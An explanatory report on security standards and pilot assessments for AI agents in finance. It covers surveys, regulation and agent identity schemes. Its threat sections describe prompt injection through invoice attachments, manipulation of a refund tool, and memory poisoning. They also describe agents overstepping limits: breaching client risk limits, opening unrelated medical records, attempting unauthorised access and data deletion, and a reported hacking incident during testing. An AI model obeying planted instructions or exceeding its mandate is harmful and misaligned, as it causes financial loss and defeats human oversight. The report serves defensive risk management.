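# Security standards and pilot assessments for AI agents in financial services

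## AI agents in finance and how they can fail

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans steps towards a goal and carries them out by using other systems. Banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms use agents to answer customers, gather documents, watch for fraud and write software, and a few firms let them start payments or trades. A security standard for such agents sets out what a firm has to control: which agent is acting and for whom, what it may access, which actions need a check first, what records the firm keeps, and how staff can stop the agent. A pilot assessment is a limited trial of an agent against stated criteria before wider use. Most of the documents on both date from 2026, and many are voluntary or still in draft.

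### How an agent works through a task

Most agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Used alone, the model returns an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent plans intermediate steps, selects tools and starts actions without continuous human direction, according to The Business Times' *The rise of the ‘digital colleague’?*, which takes its definitions from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and IBM. A tool is any function or system the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a payment interface.

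A bank might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The operator gives the agent a goal, such as paying the approved invoices due this week. The model writes a plan to open the inbox, match each invoice to a purchase order, confirm the supplier's account number and submit the payment. It then produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it, in this case to open one invoice. The model cannot run the call itself, so ordinary software around it does this and adds the invoice's text to everything the model has read so far. From that longer text the model produces its next call, perhaps a search for the purchase order. If the amounts match, it moves on to the supplier register; otherwise, it may write to the supplier or pass the invoice to a member of staff. At some point it calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number, which sends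 money out of the bank.

Because software outside the model runs every call, the bank can check each payment request before the payment goes through. But the result of each call becomes part of the text that guides the agent's next step, so whoever writes an invoice can influence what the agent does. Many agents also have a memory, which stores notes from one task for use in later ones, so an invoice can still influence payments a month later.

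### Who runs the agent

What a bank can control depends on who operates the agent and who gets to give it text.

With an internal agent, the bank chooses the model, the tools and the staff who may give instructions. DBS, OCBC and UOB in Singapore are redesigning client onboarding, customer identity checks, compliance and wealth advice around such agents, according to The Business Times. The bank can limit an internal agent's access and record every tool call, but hostile text can still reach the agent through the documents and emails it reads.

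A customer-facing agent also belongs to the bank, but members of the public type to it directly. The bank has to assume that some of them will try to trick the agent, and must keep one customer's records out of another's conversation. Consumer law applies as well. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in guidance updated in October 2026, tells businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI where this could affect the customer's decisions.

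A customer agent operates from outside the bank, on behalf of the bank's customer, and may be run by a technology company that has no contract with the bank. The bank cannot inspect the model, its instructions or the web page it has just read. It receives only a request, which it can accept, limit or refuse, and it needs some proof that the customer authorised that request. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, has noted that agents can already search across products, manage payments and investments, and transact with other agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Fintech News Hong Kong (2026) reports a forecast that a single agent would sit between a customer and all of that customer's banks and investments. Each bank would then see only part of what the agent was doing.

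### How common agents are

In recent surveys, the share of financial firms that use agents ranges from 13% to 80%. Differences in respondents and questions probably account for much of the spread.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, reported a figure of 62% in *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026). It defined agents broadly, including simple task bots as well as more autonomous systems. According to its press release, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), the alliance collected 340 responses online between 15 January and 1 March 2026 from professionals in financial firms worldwide, whom it recruited through its own membership, partner organisations and industry events. Anjuna, which sells software for controlling agents, commissioned the work. Such a sample leans towards people interested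 in the subject, so 62% is a poor estimate for banks in general.

The alliance's figures on autonomy are more useful. Among respondents whose organisations use agents, 7% said that humans make all the decisions, 55% that agents work under active human oversight, and 33% that agents act alone in low-risk situations. Only 5% said that agents operate independently for critical actions, or about 3% of the whole sample.

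In July and August 2026, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) questioned a much smaller and more uniform group of 20 large financial firms, with 78 affiliated licensed companies. The Standard (2026) reports that 30% (six firms) already used agentic AI in their business and 25% (five firms) were piloting it. Firms use it to retrieve data, draft documents, develop software, run operational workflows and support some trading activities, with varying degrees of human involvement, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* (2026). Nine in ten of the firms had connected some kind of AI tool to their internal systems. A separate study by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research found a lower rate of use. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that 13% of institutions in that study had agents in place and another 56% planned to introduce them.

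The highest adoption figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the full set of questions. Legal 500 reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and execute, and that 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

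Large firms commonly use agents that read, draft and recommend, but rarely use agents that move money on their own. These figures cover firms' own agents. The evidence on customers' agents is mostly about expectations. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 85% of respondents thought that consumers' agents would come to initiate and execute payments.

### The ways an agent fails

The industry's own list of threats comes from the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), whose cyber working group held workshops with security specialists from European banks and insurers in late 2025 and early 2026. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), which appeared in June, names six:

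- agents that use tools beyond their intended scope or raise their own privileges;
- prompt injection through data and tools;
- weaknesses in third-party components;
- loss of human oversight, with a gradual "drift" in autonomy;
- memory that reinforces its own past decisions;
- market instability when many agents react alike.

Following the paper is voluntary, and under its disclaimer it is not formal guidance for regulatory compliance. The EFR was still seeking its members' comments before promoting the practices in it. The examples are illustrative and not based on incident data, and the EFR accepts that the likelihood and impact of these risks are hard to assess at this stage. The paper is still the most concrete catalogue of what can go wrong that European banks and insurers have produced together, and most of the cases below come from it.

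Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the EFR's example, an invoice attachment contains hidden instructions to delete the audit logs after processing. The instructions could be in white text on a white page, which a clerk wouldn't see but text-extraction software would still pass to the model. The model receives its operator's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one run of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should obey. A chatbot that follows planted instructions gives a bad answer, while an agent can carry them out through a tool call. Testers measure the weakness as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.

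The damage an agent can cause depends on what it is allowed to access. The EFR describes a customer-service agent that someone manipulates into using its refund tool to send a large sum to an external account. Refunds normally go back to the account that paid, so a tool that accepts any account number and any amount gives the agent far more power than its task needs. A trick that would otherwise have produced a wrongful refund of €40 can then be used to steal a large sum. The remedy, known as least privilege, is to give an agent only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked respondents for their three greatest AI security risks, 61% named leaks of sensitive data, 33% named excessive permissions or weak authorisation for agents and tools, and 19% named prompt injection. These figures measure concern, and nobody has compared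 them with actual losses.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials does not need to trick the agent. Agents log in to other systems with keys and tokens, which are strings of characters that usually work for whoever holds them. If the invoice agent's payment key appears in a log file that a contractor can read, the contractor can send instructions straight to the payment system, and the bank's records will show them under the agent's name. A better model would not prevent this, because the model is not involved. The EFR does not give this threat a separate heading, but it asks for a separate identity for each agent. In the alliance's survey, 19% of respondents put exposed credentials among their top three risks. The alliance also cites a vendor's estimate that financial firms have 96 machine identities for every human one, and warns that such figures vary with source and method.

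An agent can also behave exactly as designed and still go wrong because something it relies on has been corrupted. In the EFR's insurance example, criminals compromise an outside identity-verification agent, which then vouches for people who do not exist, and the insurer pays their claims. Attackers can also corrupt an agent's memory. One who gets the invoice agent to save a note that a supplier has changed banks may collect next month's payment, long after anyone would think to check the message that planted the note. Memory can also cause problems without an attacker. In another EFR example, a credit agent compares new applicants with its own stored rejections and settles into an increasingly narrow pattern.

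Plain error is less dramatic but may well prove more common. For example, an agent might pay an invoice twice because the supplier emailed it and then posted a paper copy with a slightly different reference. The agent had permission to pay that supplier, and the account and amounts were correct. In Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work* (2026), Ali Sarrafi, who runs the company Kovant, described the general problem as agents performing valid actions in the wrong context. That is one executive's judgement, not a research finding, but Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, made a related point when she warned that agentic AI can compound errors across several steps, as The Standard reports. An agent that misreads a decimal point may carry the wrong figure through to the payment in seconds, whereas a clerk would have a chance to notice the mistake at the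 next stage.

The last failure occurs when an agent exceeds its limits while pursuing its task. In one of the EFR's hypothetical examples, a wealth-management agent meets its return goal by moving a client's portfolio into volatile assets, which breaks the client's risk limits. In another, an insurance agent opens medical records unrelated to a claim in order to "improve reasoning". Neither agent has been attacked or has misread anything. Each step serves the agent's goal, and the limits rely on the agent to follow them. Real agents have also exceeded their limits. The Business Times notes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had hacked into another company's systems during testing.

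### Why finance raises the stakes

Checking an AI agent's work afterward protects far less in payments than in most office work, where someone can edit a bad draft. A bad payment may be final, because many transfers settle within seconds and the sender then depends on the recipient, or the recipient's bank, to return the money. If the recipient is a thief, they have usually moved the money by the time anyone asks for it back.

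Financial firms also depend on one another and on the same few suppliers. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest AI model providers accounted for 54% of the model-provider relationships reported in the UK survey, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of relationships in their category. Members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum of firms and officials, observed in February that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can produce linked failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ. Failures can also spread through markets. In the EFR's example, several institutions use similar trading agents, and a small shock triggers simultaneous selling and a crash.

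Regulators have grown more concerned about this over the year, though they describe it as something that could happen, not something that has. In April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had yet to deploy agents in ways that pose systemic risk, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). By November the committee was examining what happens when many agents respond to similar information, and the Bank warned that this could amplify volatility and strain liquidity, the ready supply of cash and buyers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A standard that covers only one agent in one bank will miss this kind of harm.

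Licensed financial firms must keep records that let them reconstruct who did what and on whose authority. An agent that makes forty tool calls to settle one invoice leaves a much longer trail than a clerk does. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 23% of respondents ranked poor auditability or monitoring of AI actions among their top three risks. The alliance also points out that liability stays with the regulated institution, so a bank cannot pass it to the model's developer or to the agent.

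Much of banking security rests on verifying identity, which was never a complete defence. In February 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior executives, a case the alliance recounts. Verifying the employee's identity would not have exposed the false instruction. Agents make this weakness routine. The alliance's *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments?* (2026) explains that payment systems generally look for proof that a person approved a transaction at a specific moment. A customer's agent may make a purchase while the customer is asleep. The alliance gives the example of an instruction to book the cheapest refundable flight under $600. If the agent logs in correctly but buys a non-refundable ticket for $590, the purchase falls outside the mandate, the recorded statement of what an agent may do, for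 whom, and within what limits. A bank that sees only the login and the amount cannot detect the error.

Likewise, the invoice agent's login shows only that the request came from something holding the right key. It cannot show that the invoice was genuine, that the account belonged to the supplier, or that nobody had already paid the bill. Every failure described above can get past a login check, because a thief with a stolen key presents a real credential, and in the other cases the real agent logs in.

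## Existing rules and standards and what they require of agents

The most detailed official advice on controlling AI agents in finance is voluntary. Most of the binding rules are older and do not mention agents, but they already cover much of what an agent does inside a bank.

A law binds every firm in its scope, and a regulator can penalise a breach. A supervisory guideline sets out what a regulator will look for. In Singapore, failing to follow one is not an offence, but MAS can count the failure against a firm when assessing its risk. Firms can choose whether to follow a voluntary framework. The issuing authority may still revise a draft.

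### Binding law in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to most regulated financial firms, including banks, insurers, investment firms and payment institutions. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) and has no rules specifically for AI agents. But its definition of an ICT asset includes any software in the systems a firm uses, so it applies to an agent that a bank runs just as it does to the bank's payment software.

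Firms must restrict access to their systems to what approved functions need. The European Commission's technical standards under DORA, adopted in 2024, also explicitly require least privilege and require firms to avoid combinations of access rights that would let a user bypass a control. On this basis, an agent that pays suppliers should not be able to change a supplier's account number and then submit a payment to that account.

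The standards fit agents less well on identity. A bank must be able to tell at all times which user did what, and must keep shared accounts to a minimum. But the duty to assign a unique identity covers staff of the firm or its suppliers, and an agent is not a member of staff. If a bank ran six agents through one service account, it would struggle to show which of them had made a payment. The wording of the rule does not settle whether each agent needs its own account, so the bank would have to argue for that from the rule's purpose.

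DORA also requires most firms to test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, a simulated attack on live systems, at least every three years. Firms must detect anomalies and report major incidents, giving first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. They must also build their networks so that they can sever connections instantly. This gives a bank only part of what it needs to stop an agent, because the agent's credentials may still work elsewhere.

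A bank that rents its agent, or the model the agent uses, from a supplier remains fully responsible for compliance. It must keep a register of its ICT suppliers. For critical functions, it also needs audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier.

DORA does not require a person to approve individual payments, and it has no test for whether an agent acted within its mandate, so an agent could comply with every access rule above and still buy the wrong ticket.

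### Supervisory expectations in Asia and the UK

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and risk management systems, while Sections 5 and 6 cover controls over the AI life cycle and the staff and technology to run them.

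In the first phase, a Singapore bank with an invoice agent would add it to an inventory of the bank's AI. The entry should include the approved uses, the training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The bank would also assess the agent's risk, considering its autonomy and the consequences if it performed badly. Testing, monitoring and human oversight belong to the second phase. A bank that started using an agent in December 2026 could therefore run it for almost two years before those expectations took effect, although MAS's existing rules on technology risk would apply in the meantime.

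MAS scales its expectations to the harm that poor performance could cause. Basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. This distinction is harder to maintain with agents. A program that drafts emails poses a different risk once someone lets it send them, but the model and its inventory entry may still look much the same. A bank ought to catch such changes through change management, which the guidelines include among the life-cycle controls.

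Firms also remain accountable for AI that a third party develops or operates. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, a firm should apply compensating controls if a supplier cannot give enough assurance, and consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service if the risk is still too high. MAS cited agents that operate autonomously and use tools as a reason to review controls regularly.

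MAS has left most of the detail on agents for later and plans to consult the sector in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. The more specific Singapore text so far is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), an industry white paper that MAS published with financial and technology firms in July 2026 (Rahmat Lim, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). Elsewhere in Asia, China issued opinions with 32 measures for banks and insurers in June 2026, and Hong Kong issued its ART guidance in October.

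In the UK, the FCA's October 2026 document on AI contains 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) quotes the FCA's description of the good examples as illustrative and non-exhaustive, and relevant to agentic AI as well as older kinds. The document draws partly on the FCA's own testing programmes for firms, and covers AI that a firm builds, buys, receives inside another product or gives to staff to support decisions. A firm can use it to compare its arrangements with those of others, but a firm that follows an example is still responsible for judging its own case.

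### The United States

American banks can use several federal documents. The Treasury published a framework in February 2026, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance for its examiners in November. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an initiative on standards for agents and has summarised the responses it received.

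Examiner guidance is written for the officials who inspect banks, so banks encounter it through the questions those officials ask. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract adopts them, but they can have influence well beyond the United States. The international practices described below, for example, already refer firms to NIST's work on agents.

American banks have long had departments that check models before use, which they built on model-risk guidance issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC in 2011. That guidance does not fit agents well. It defined a model as a method that turns input data, which could be qualitative, into "quantitative estimates". A fraud score meets that definition, but an agent's decision to open a file, write to a supplier or submit a payment does not, because it is an action. A bank that followed the 2011 wording closely could validate the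 fraud score an agent consults without examining what the agent does with it.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies, but its decisions are not legally binding. It published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as a consultation draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. The FSB called the practices a menu and said it did not intend them as an international standard. In the draft, it also "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them.

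DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) sets out 12 practices. Four concern the whole organisation: board oversight, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight apply over the life of an AI system and cover risk assessment, the choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and suppliers. Most would suit a credit-scoring model as well as an agent. The material specific to agents is mainly under human oversight and cyber security, where the draft is more concrete than anything in DORA or in press accounts of the Singapore guidelines.

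A bank that applied the draft to its invoice agent would first give the agent its own identifier. It would then list the actions the agent may never take and those that need a person's approval. It would restrict which data, systems and other agents the agent could reach until it was confident that the agent behaved safely. It would also apply least privilege to the agent and to any sub-agents, meaning agents that the first one gives parts of a task.

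Payments need extra controls, especially where the money belongs to customers. The FSB suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, an audit trail, and restrictions on direct access to payment systems so that a person carries out the transfer. The bank would also record which tools the agent used, the reasoning it gave for each decision and what it counted as success. The bank can use this log to spot an agent that has begun to read more customer records than its task needs. The recorded reasoning is weaker evidence than the tool calls, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match what produced the action.

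The draft distinguishes several degrees of human involvement. At the highest, a person approves every decision, which suits work where accuracy matters more than speed. At a lower degree, people step in only when the system has low confidence or a customer becomes frustrated. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the FSB describes a "human-in-command", who decides how much autonomy to allow and sets the limits. Any of these arrangements can include a kill switch, ranging from a complete stop to a gradual return of the work to staff.

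A human reviewer achieves little if they cannot or will not intervene, so the FSB wants reviewers to have the ability, authority and incentive to do so. It also wants staff who did not build the system to monitor it after launch. Firms should also study the reviewers' decisions. For example, if a supervisor has approved an agent's last 400 payment requests, the bank needs to find out whether the requests were all sound or the supervisor has stopped checking them.

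The FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents in the final text because of feedback on the draft, growing interest among firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB now calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. Staff and auditors can then check whether the agent sought approval when required. A bank might, for instance, require approval for any payment to an account that a supplier registered in the past 30 days, whatever the amount. The FSB leaves the choice of triggers and thresholds to each firm.

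The FSB's draft had advised firms, as they used more agents, to adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB replaced this advice with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees had practical merits, since banks already know how to give each employee a manager, review access when someone changes jobs and close accounts when someone leaves. But it could also lead firms to expect human judgement from agents. An employee told to raise a client's return will usually understand that the client's risk limits still apply, even if nobody repeats them, but an agent may not.

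Agents can also change after approval. According to the final text, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), an agent's actions and capabilities may shift when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. An agent that a bank approved in March may therefore behave quite differently by September, even though the model is the same. Banks can keep the useful personnel procedures, but they need to reassess an agent at points where they would not reassess an employee.

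The table compares DORA, the Singapore guidelines and the FSB's practices. The FSB column follows the June draft, except for the approval triggers, which come from the final text.

| Control | DORA: binding law | Singapore guidelines: supervisory expectation | FSB practices: voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Users identifiable at all times; unique identities for staff | Inventory of AI that names the people accountable | An individual identifier for each agent |
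| Permissions | Least privilege; no combinations of rights that defeat a control | Controls in proportion to risk, with autonomy as a factor | Least privilege for agents and sub-agents; a list of prohibited actions |
| Tools | Record of ICT assets and the links between them | Approved uses in the inventory | Limits on data, systems and other agents until the firm is confident |
| Testing | Yearly for critical systems; threat-led tests for selected firms | Testing through the life cycle, by October 2028 | Attack tests, including tests of how agents interact |
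| Monitoring | Detection of anomalies; reports of major incidents | Monitoring and change management, by October 2028 | Records of tool use, intermediate steps and outcomes |
| Human approval | No rule for individual agent actions | Human oversight, by October 2028 | Risk-based triggers; approval or dual authorisation for larger payments |
| Shutdown | Network connections that the firm can sever instantly | Limits on, or suspension of, third-party AI that exceeds the firm's risk appetite | A kill switch, from full stop to gradual handover |

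### Threats with thin coverage

Existing rules cover stolen credentials and excessive access better than other threats. Banks faced both long before they had agents, and the rules on authentication and access apply to agents with little change.

Prompt injection is harder to regulate through access rules because the attacker works through an agent that is authorised to use the system. The FSB draft suggests attack tests and AI-powered firewalls that screen for planted instructions. A firewall blocks some attempts, but the model may still follow the instructions that get through. In an FSB example reported by DIGIT, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Least privilege limits the damage, but an attacker can still misuse the access an agent needs.

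Testing under DORA may not cover this weakness either. The FSB sees potential for adding AI scenarios to threat-led penetration tests, but says the ethical, legal and practical implications need more work first. For now, a bank could pass a demanding test of its network in which no one sends its invoice agent a malicious invoice.

The FSB's list of oversight steps for agents does not cover memory. A supervisor could extend the separate practice on data governance, which calls for accurate and secure data when a firm uses AI, to the notes an agent keeps. But a firm following the list would not find advice on who may write to an agent's memory or how long a note should last. The steps can also miss simple mistakes. A duplicate payment of €300 may fall below the value at which approval is required, and the audit trail would reveal it only to someone who checked.

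These documents largely do not cover agents that customers use. A bank can assign an identifier to its own agent, list it in an inventory and test it, but it cannot do this with a customer's agent. DORA defines an ICT asset in terms of systems the firm uses, so the law protects the bank's side of the connection but gives the bank no standard way to establish who sent the agent or what the customer authorised.

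The rules also leave a gap around market-wide failures, because nearly all the duties apply to firms individually. The FSB asks each firm to track its dependence on particular AI suppliers and suggests joint exercises with those suppliers. DORA goes further by letting EU authorities directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. These measures address the failure of a shared supplier, but they would not stop well-controlled trading agents at different firms from all selling at once.

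### Voluntary guidance or specific requirements

US bank associations want guidance on agents to remain voluntary and technology-neutral, with the same principles applying to any technology. Others want specific requirements.

One argument for flexible rules is that the field changes quickly. The FSB dropped its "synthetic employees" recommendation four months after proposing it. If the recommendation had been law, banks might have spent those months building personnel procedures for software, and legislators would have had to repeal it. Flexible rules can also account for a firm's size. A rule written for a global bank's trading agents could be far too burdensome for a small insurer that uses one agent to sort its post. Technology-neutral rules also avoid arguments about whether a given product counts as an agent, and DORA has a broad reach without using the word.

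Firms that operate in many countries also have an interest in common principles, because detailed national rules could force them to build the same agent differently for different countries. The global trade body GFMA (2026) welcomed the FSB's work as part of a "globally consistent and coordinated approach". The Business Times reported strong support for broad principles in Singapore's consultation, though financial firms have an interest in rules that leave them more discretion.

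Principles leave firms unsure how to comply, however. Respondents to the same Singapore consultation asked whether they could rely on existing governance structures, how to handle AI embedded in other products and whether basic policies would be enough, according to The Straits Times. In the UK, a recommendation from the House of Commons Treasury Committee led the FCA to publish its examples. Vague wording also makes compliance hard to check. One bank might set its "certain value" for human approval at £500 and another at £5 million, and both could say they followed the FSB's advice.

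The strongest reason to make controls mandatory is that a bank does not bear the full cost of its own failures. A badly controlled agent can send stolen money through other banks or add to a market fall, and a firm that skips voluntary controls saves money while its competitors pay for theirs. Banks also cannot leave the problem to the companies that build the models. Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said in autumn 2026 that frontier AI companies' safeguards were insufficient for the risks of increasingly capable systems, according to CNA. Her government is studying whether high-risk uses need new safety measures.

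Regulators can decide separately whether a rule is binding and how specific it is about technology, though the argument often treats these as one choice. DORA is binding and technology-neutral, while the FSB's practices are voluntary and in places specific about agents. A regulator could make a few results compulsory, such as being able to trace every payment to an agent and a responsible person, and let firms choose the technology. That would address much of the concern about outdated rules while keeping the basic controls mandatory. It works less well for approval thresholds and test methods, where regulators have little experience and a number fixed in 2026 could soon look arbitrary.

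Banks can also face pressure to follow voluntary texts that never become binding. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* notes that the FSB directed its findings at boards and senior management. After a serious loss, a supervisor could reasonably ask a board why it had ignored them. A bank that departs from the practices would be wise to record its reasons at the time.

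## Verifying an agent's identity and authority

A bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs to know which agent sent it, whom the agent acts for and what that person allowed it to do. Banks have long checked these things for employees and ordinary software, but the same methods work poorly for agents. Existing technical standards cover much of what a bank needs to identify its own agents, but most schemes for recognising a customer's agent are still proposals.

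### Why staff accounts and application keys do not fit

An employee account belongs to one person, who usually keeps it for years, but an agent may exist for only a few minutes. An invoice agent might start a sub-agent for each of 40 invoices, and all 40 could shut down before the IT department had created an account for the first.

Some firms run an agent under the account of the employee it acts for. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that such an agent can impersonate the employee and use all of the employee's access. If a clerk's agent changed a supplier's account number, the log would show the clerk's name. The clerk could deny making the change, and the bank would struggle to prove who had.

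An application key, which lets one program call another, works for whoever holds it, and it often gives broad access and lasts a long time. If the invoice agent shared its key with 40 sub-agents, the bank could not cut off one sub-agent without cutting off all of them.

Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying these to the person or system that operates it. Taiwan's financial regulator took a similar approach in a consultation document of 13 October 2026. NOWnews reports that the document treats agents as non-human identities that a firm should verify continuously and never trust by default. The document does not replace existing rules.

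### From registration to revocation

The bank first registers its invoice agent, giving it an identifier and recording its owner, purpose, model and tools. There is no agreed list of what a registry entry should contain. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which details are essential and whether they should be fixed or change with the task. A bank could keep a permanent entry for the invoice agent and give each run and each sub-agent a temporary identity that refers to that entry.

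When an agent starts a run, the bank's identity system issues it a credential. Under SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying software, the system can check which program is requesting a cryptographic identity and where that program is running before issuing one. The agent then signs messages with a secret key, and other systems can verify the signatures with the matching public key without learning the secret key.

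The credential identifies the agent but does not show who authorised the task. To record that approval, a bank can use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. The head of accounts logs in to the bank's authorisation server and approves the task, and the server issues the agent a token. The token can record the approver, the agent, the system it is meant for and its expiry time. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, it can also specify 12 invoices and a total of €18,000, whereas an older token might simply have allowed "payments".

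Least privilege applies to sub-agents too, so a sub-agent that only reads invoices should not have permission to pay them. Transaction Tokens, a specification NIST describes, is meant to carry these permissions along a chain of agents and narrow them at each step.

The agent presents its token to the payment system with the payment request. The system checks that the right server issued the token, that the token is meant for this system and that it has not expired. A thief who copied the token could pass those checks. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, another extension of OAuth, prevents many such thefts by linking the token to the agent's secret key. The agent has to sign each request with that key, so a thief who finds only the token, for example in a log file, cannot use it.

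Short expiry times limit the damage from a leaked token. A token that lasts five minutes also doesn't need to be cancelled when the task ends. The bank can revoke a token early, but this may not take effect immediately, because many systems check the signature and expiry time themselves without contacting the server that issued the token. A token revoked at 10:01 may still work at 10:04. For a large payment, the payment system can first check with the server that the token is still valid. The bank also has to revoke any tokens the agent passed to sub-agents. Otherwise a sub-agent could keep using a valid token after the bank had stopped its parent agent.

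Some tasks, such as watching air fares, last for weeks. The agent could renew its token every hour, and the bank could check at each renewal that the customer still wanted the flight.

NIST has yet to turn its concept paper into guidance. It took comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for superintelligence), summarizes those comments and invites further feedback. The concept paper's three use cases are office work, security and software development, so even a finished guide might include little about payments. Booth and colleagues also leave outside agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, which for a bank excludes customers' agents.

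### Singapore's Know Your Agent protocol

Know Your Agent (KYA) procedures establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. The name comes from "know your customer", the identity checks banks carry out on people. Chia Der Jiun, managing director of MAS, announced a common KYA protocol on 19 November 2026. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* describes it as a proposal whose development MAS will facilitate. The protocol is part of the next phase of the SAFR project, whose July white paper already included a check on whether an agent is recognised and registered.

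According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, the protocol would tell a bank who the agent is, whom it represents, and its authority, mandate, origin and reliability. For the customer who wants the cheapest refundable flight under $600, the bank would learn which agent was calling and which account holder it represented. The authority might be permission to pay from the customer's current account. The mandate would contain the customer's instruction, including the price limit and the word "refundable". The origin would identify the company behind the agent.

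Reliability is the hardest item to supply. A signature can prove that a customer approved a mandate, but someone has to judge whether an agent is reliable. Developers have an interest in judging their own agents favourably. An independent tester would be more credible, but its assessment would go out of date as the agent changed. The protocol will need to specify who vouches for an agent and how long that assessment remains valid.

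The bank would then decide what the agent may do. It might refuse an unknown agent, let a better-documented one read balances, and allow a third to pay existing payees up to a daily limit. Chia's principle is that assurance and controls should increase with an agent's discretion and the impact of its actions. Banks would also set up a dedicated secure channel for agents, which would let them set limits that apply only to agents and close the channel in an emergency while customers continued to use the app.

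Without such a channel, a bank has to infer from behaviour whether a person or an agent is using an account. BioCatch sells software that looks for unusual behaviour, synthetic input and signs of the systems on which agents run. Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls* reports that nearly half of the agent activity BioCatch detected in customer sessions took place during account opening. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells a product under the KYA name, found that agent traffic rose by more than 750% in the first half of 2026. Both companies profit from concern about agents, and the 750% rise may have started from a very low base. Lloyds and several payment firms are also working on agent identity.

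### Why customers should not share their logins

Some customers already give agents their bank passwords. Chia advised against this, citing "insufficient assurance of safety". A password lets the agent do everything the customer can do online, with no price limit and no end date. The bank may mistake the agent for the customer. To withdraw the agent's access, the customer has to change the password, and may not know whether the agent's developer has kept another way into the account.

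The practice appears to be spreading in the United States. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) cites a late-October Axios report that banks had detected agents in customers' accounts. Many seemed to have valid logins from customers, but others seemed to have entered without permission. JPMorgan Chase changed its terms on 27 October to bar third parties from logging in with customers' details. Singapore's three large banks do not yet give outside agents access, according to The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*.

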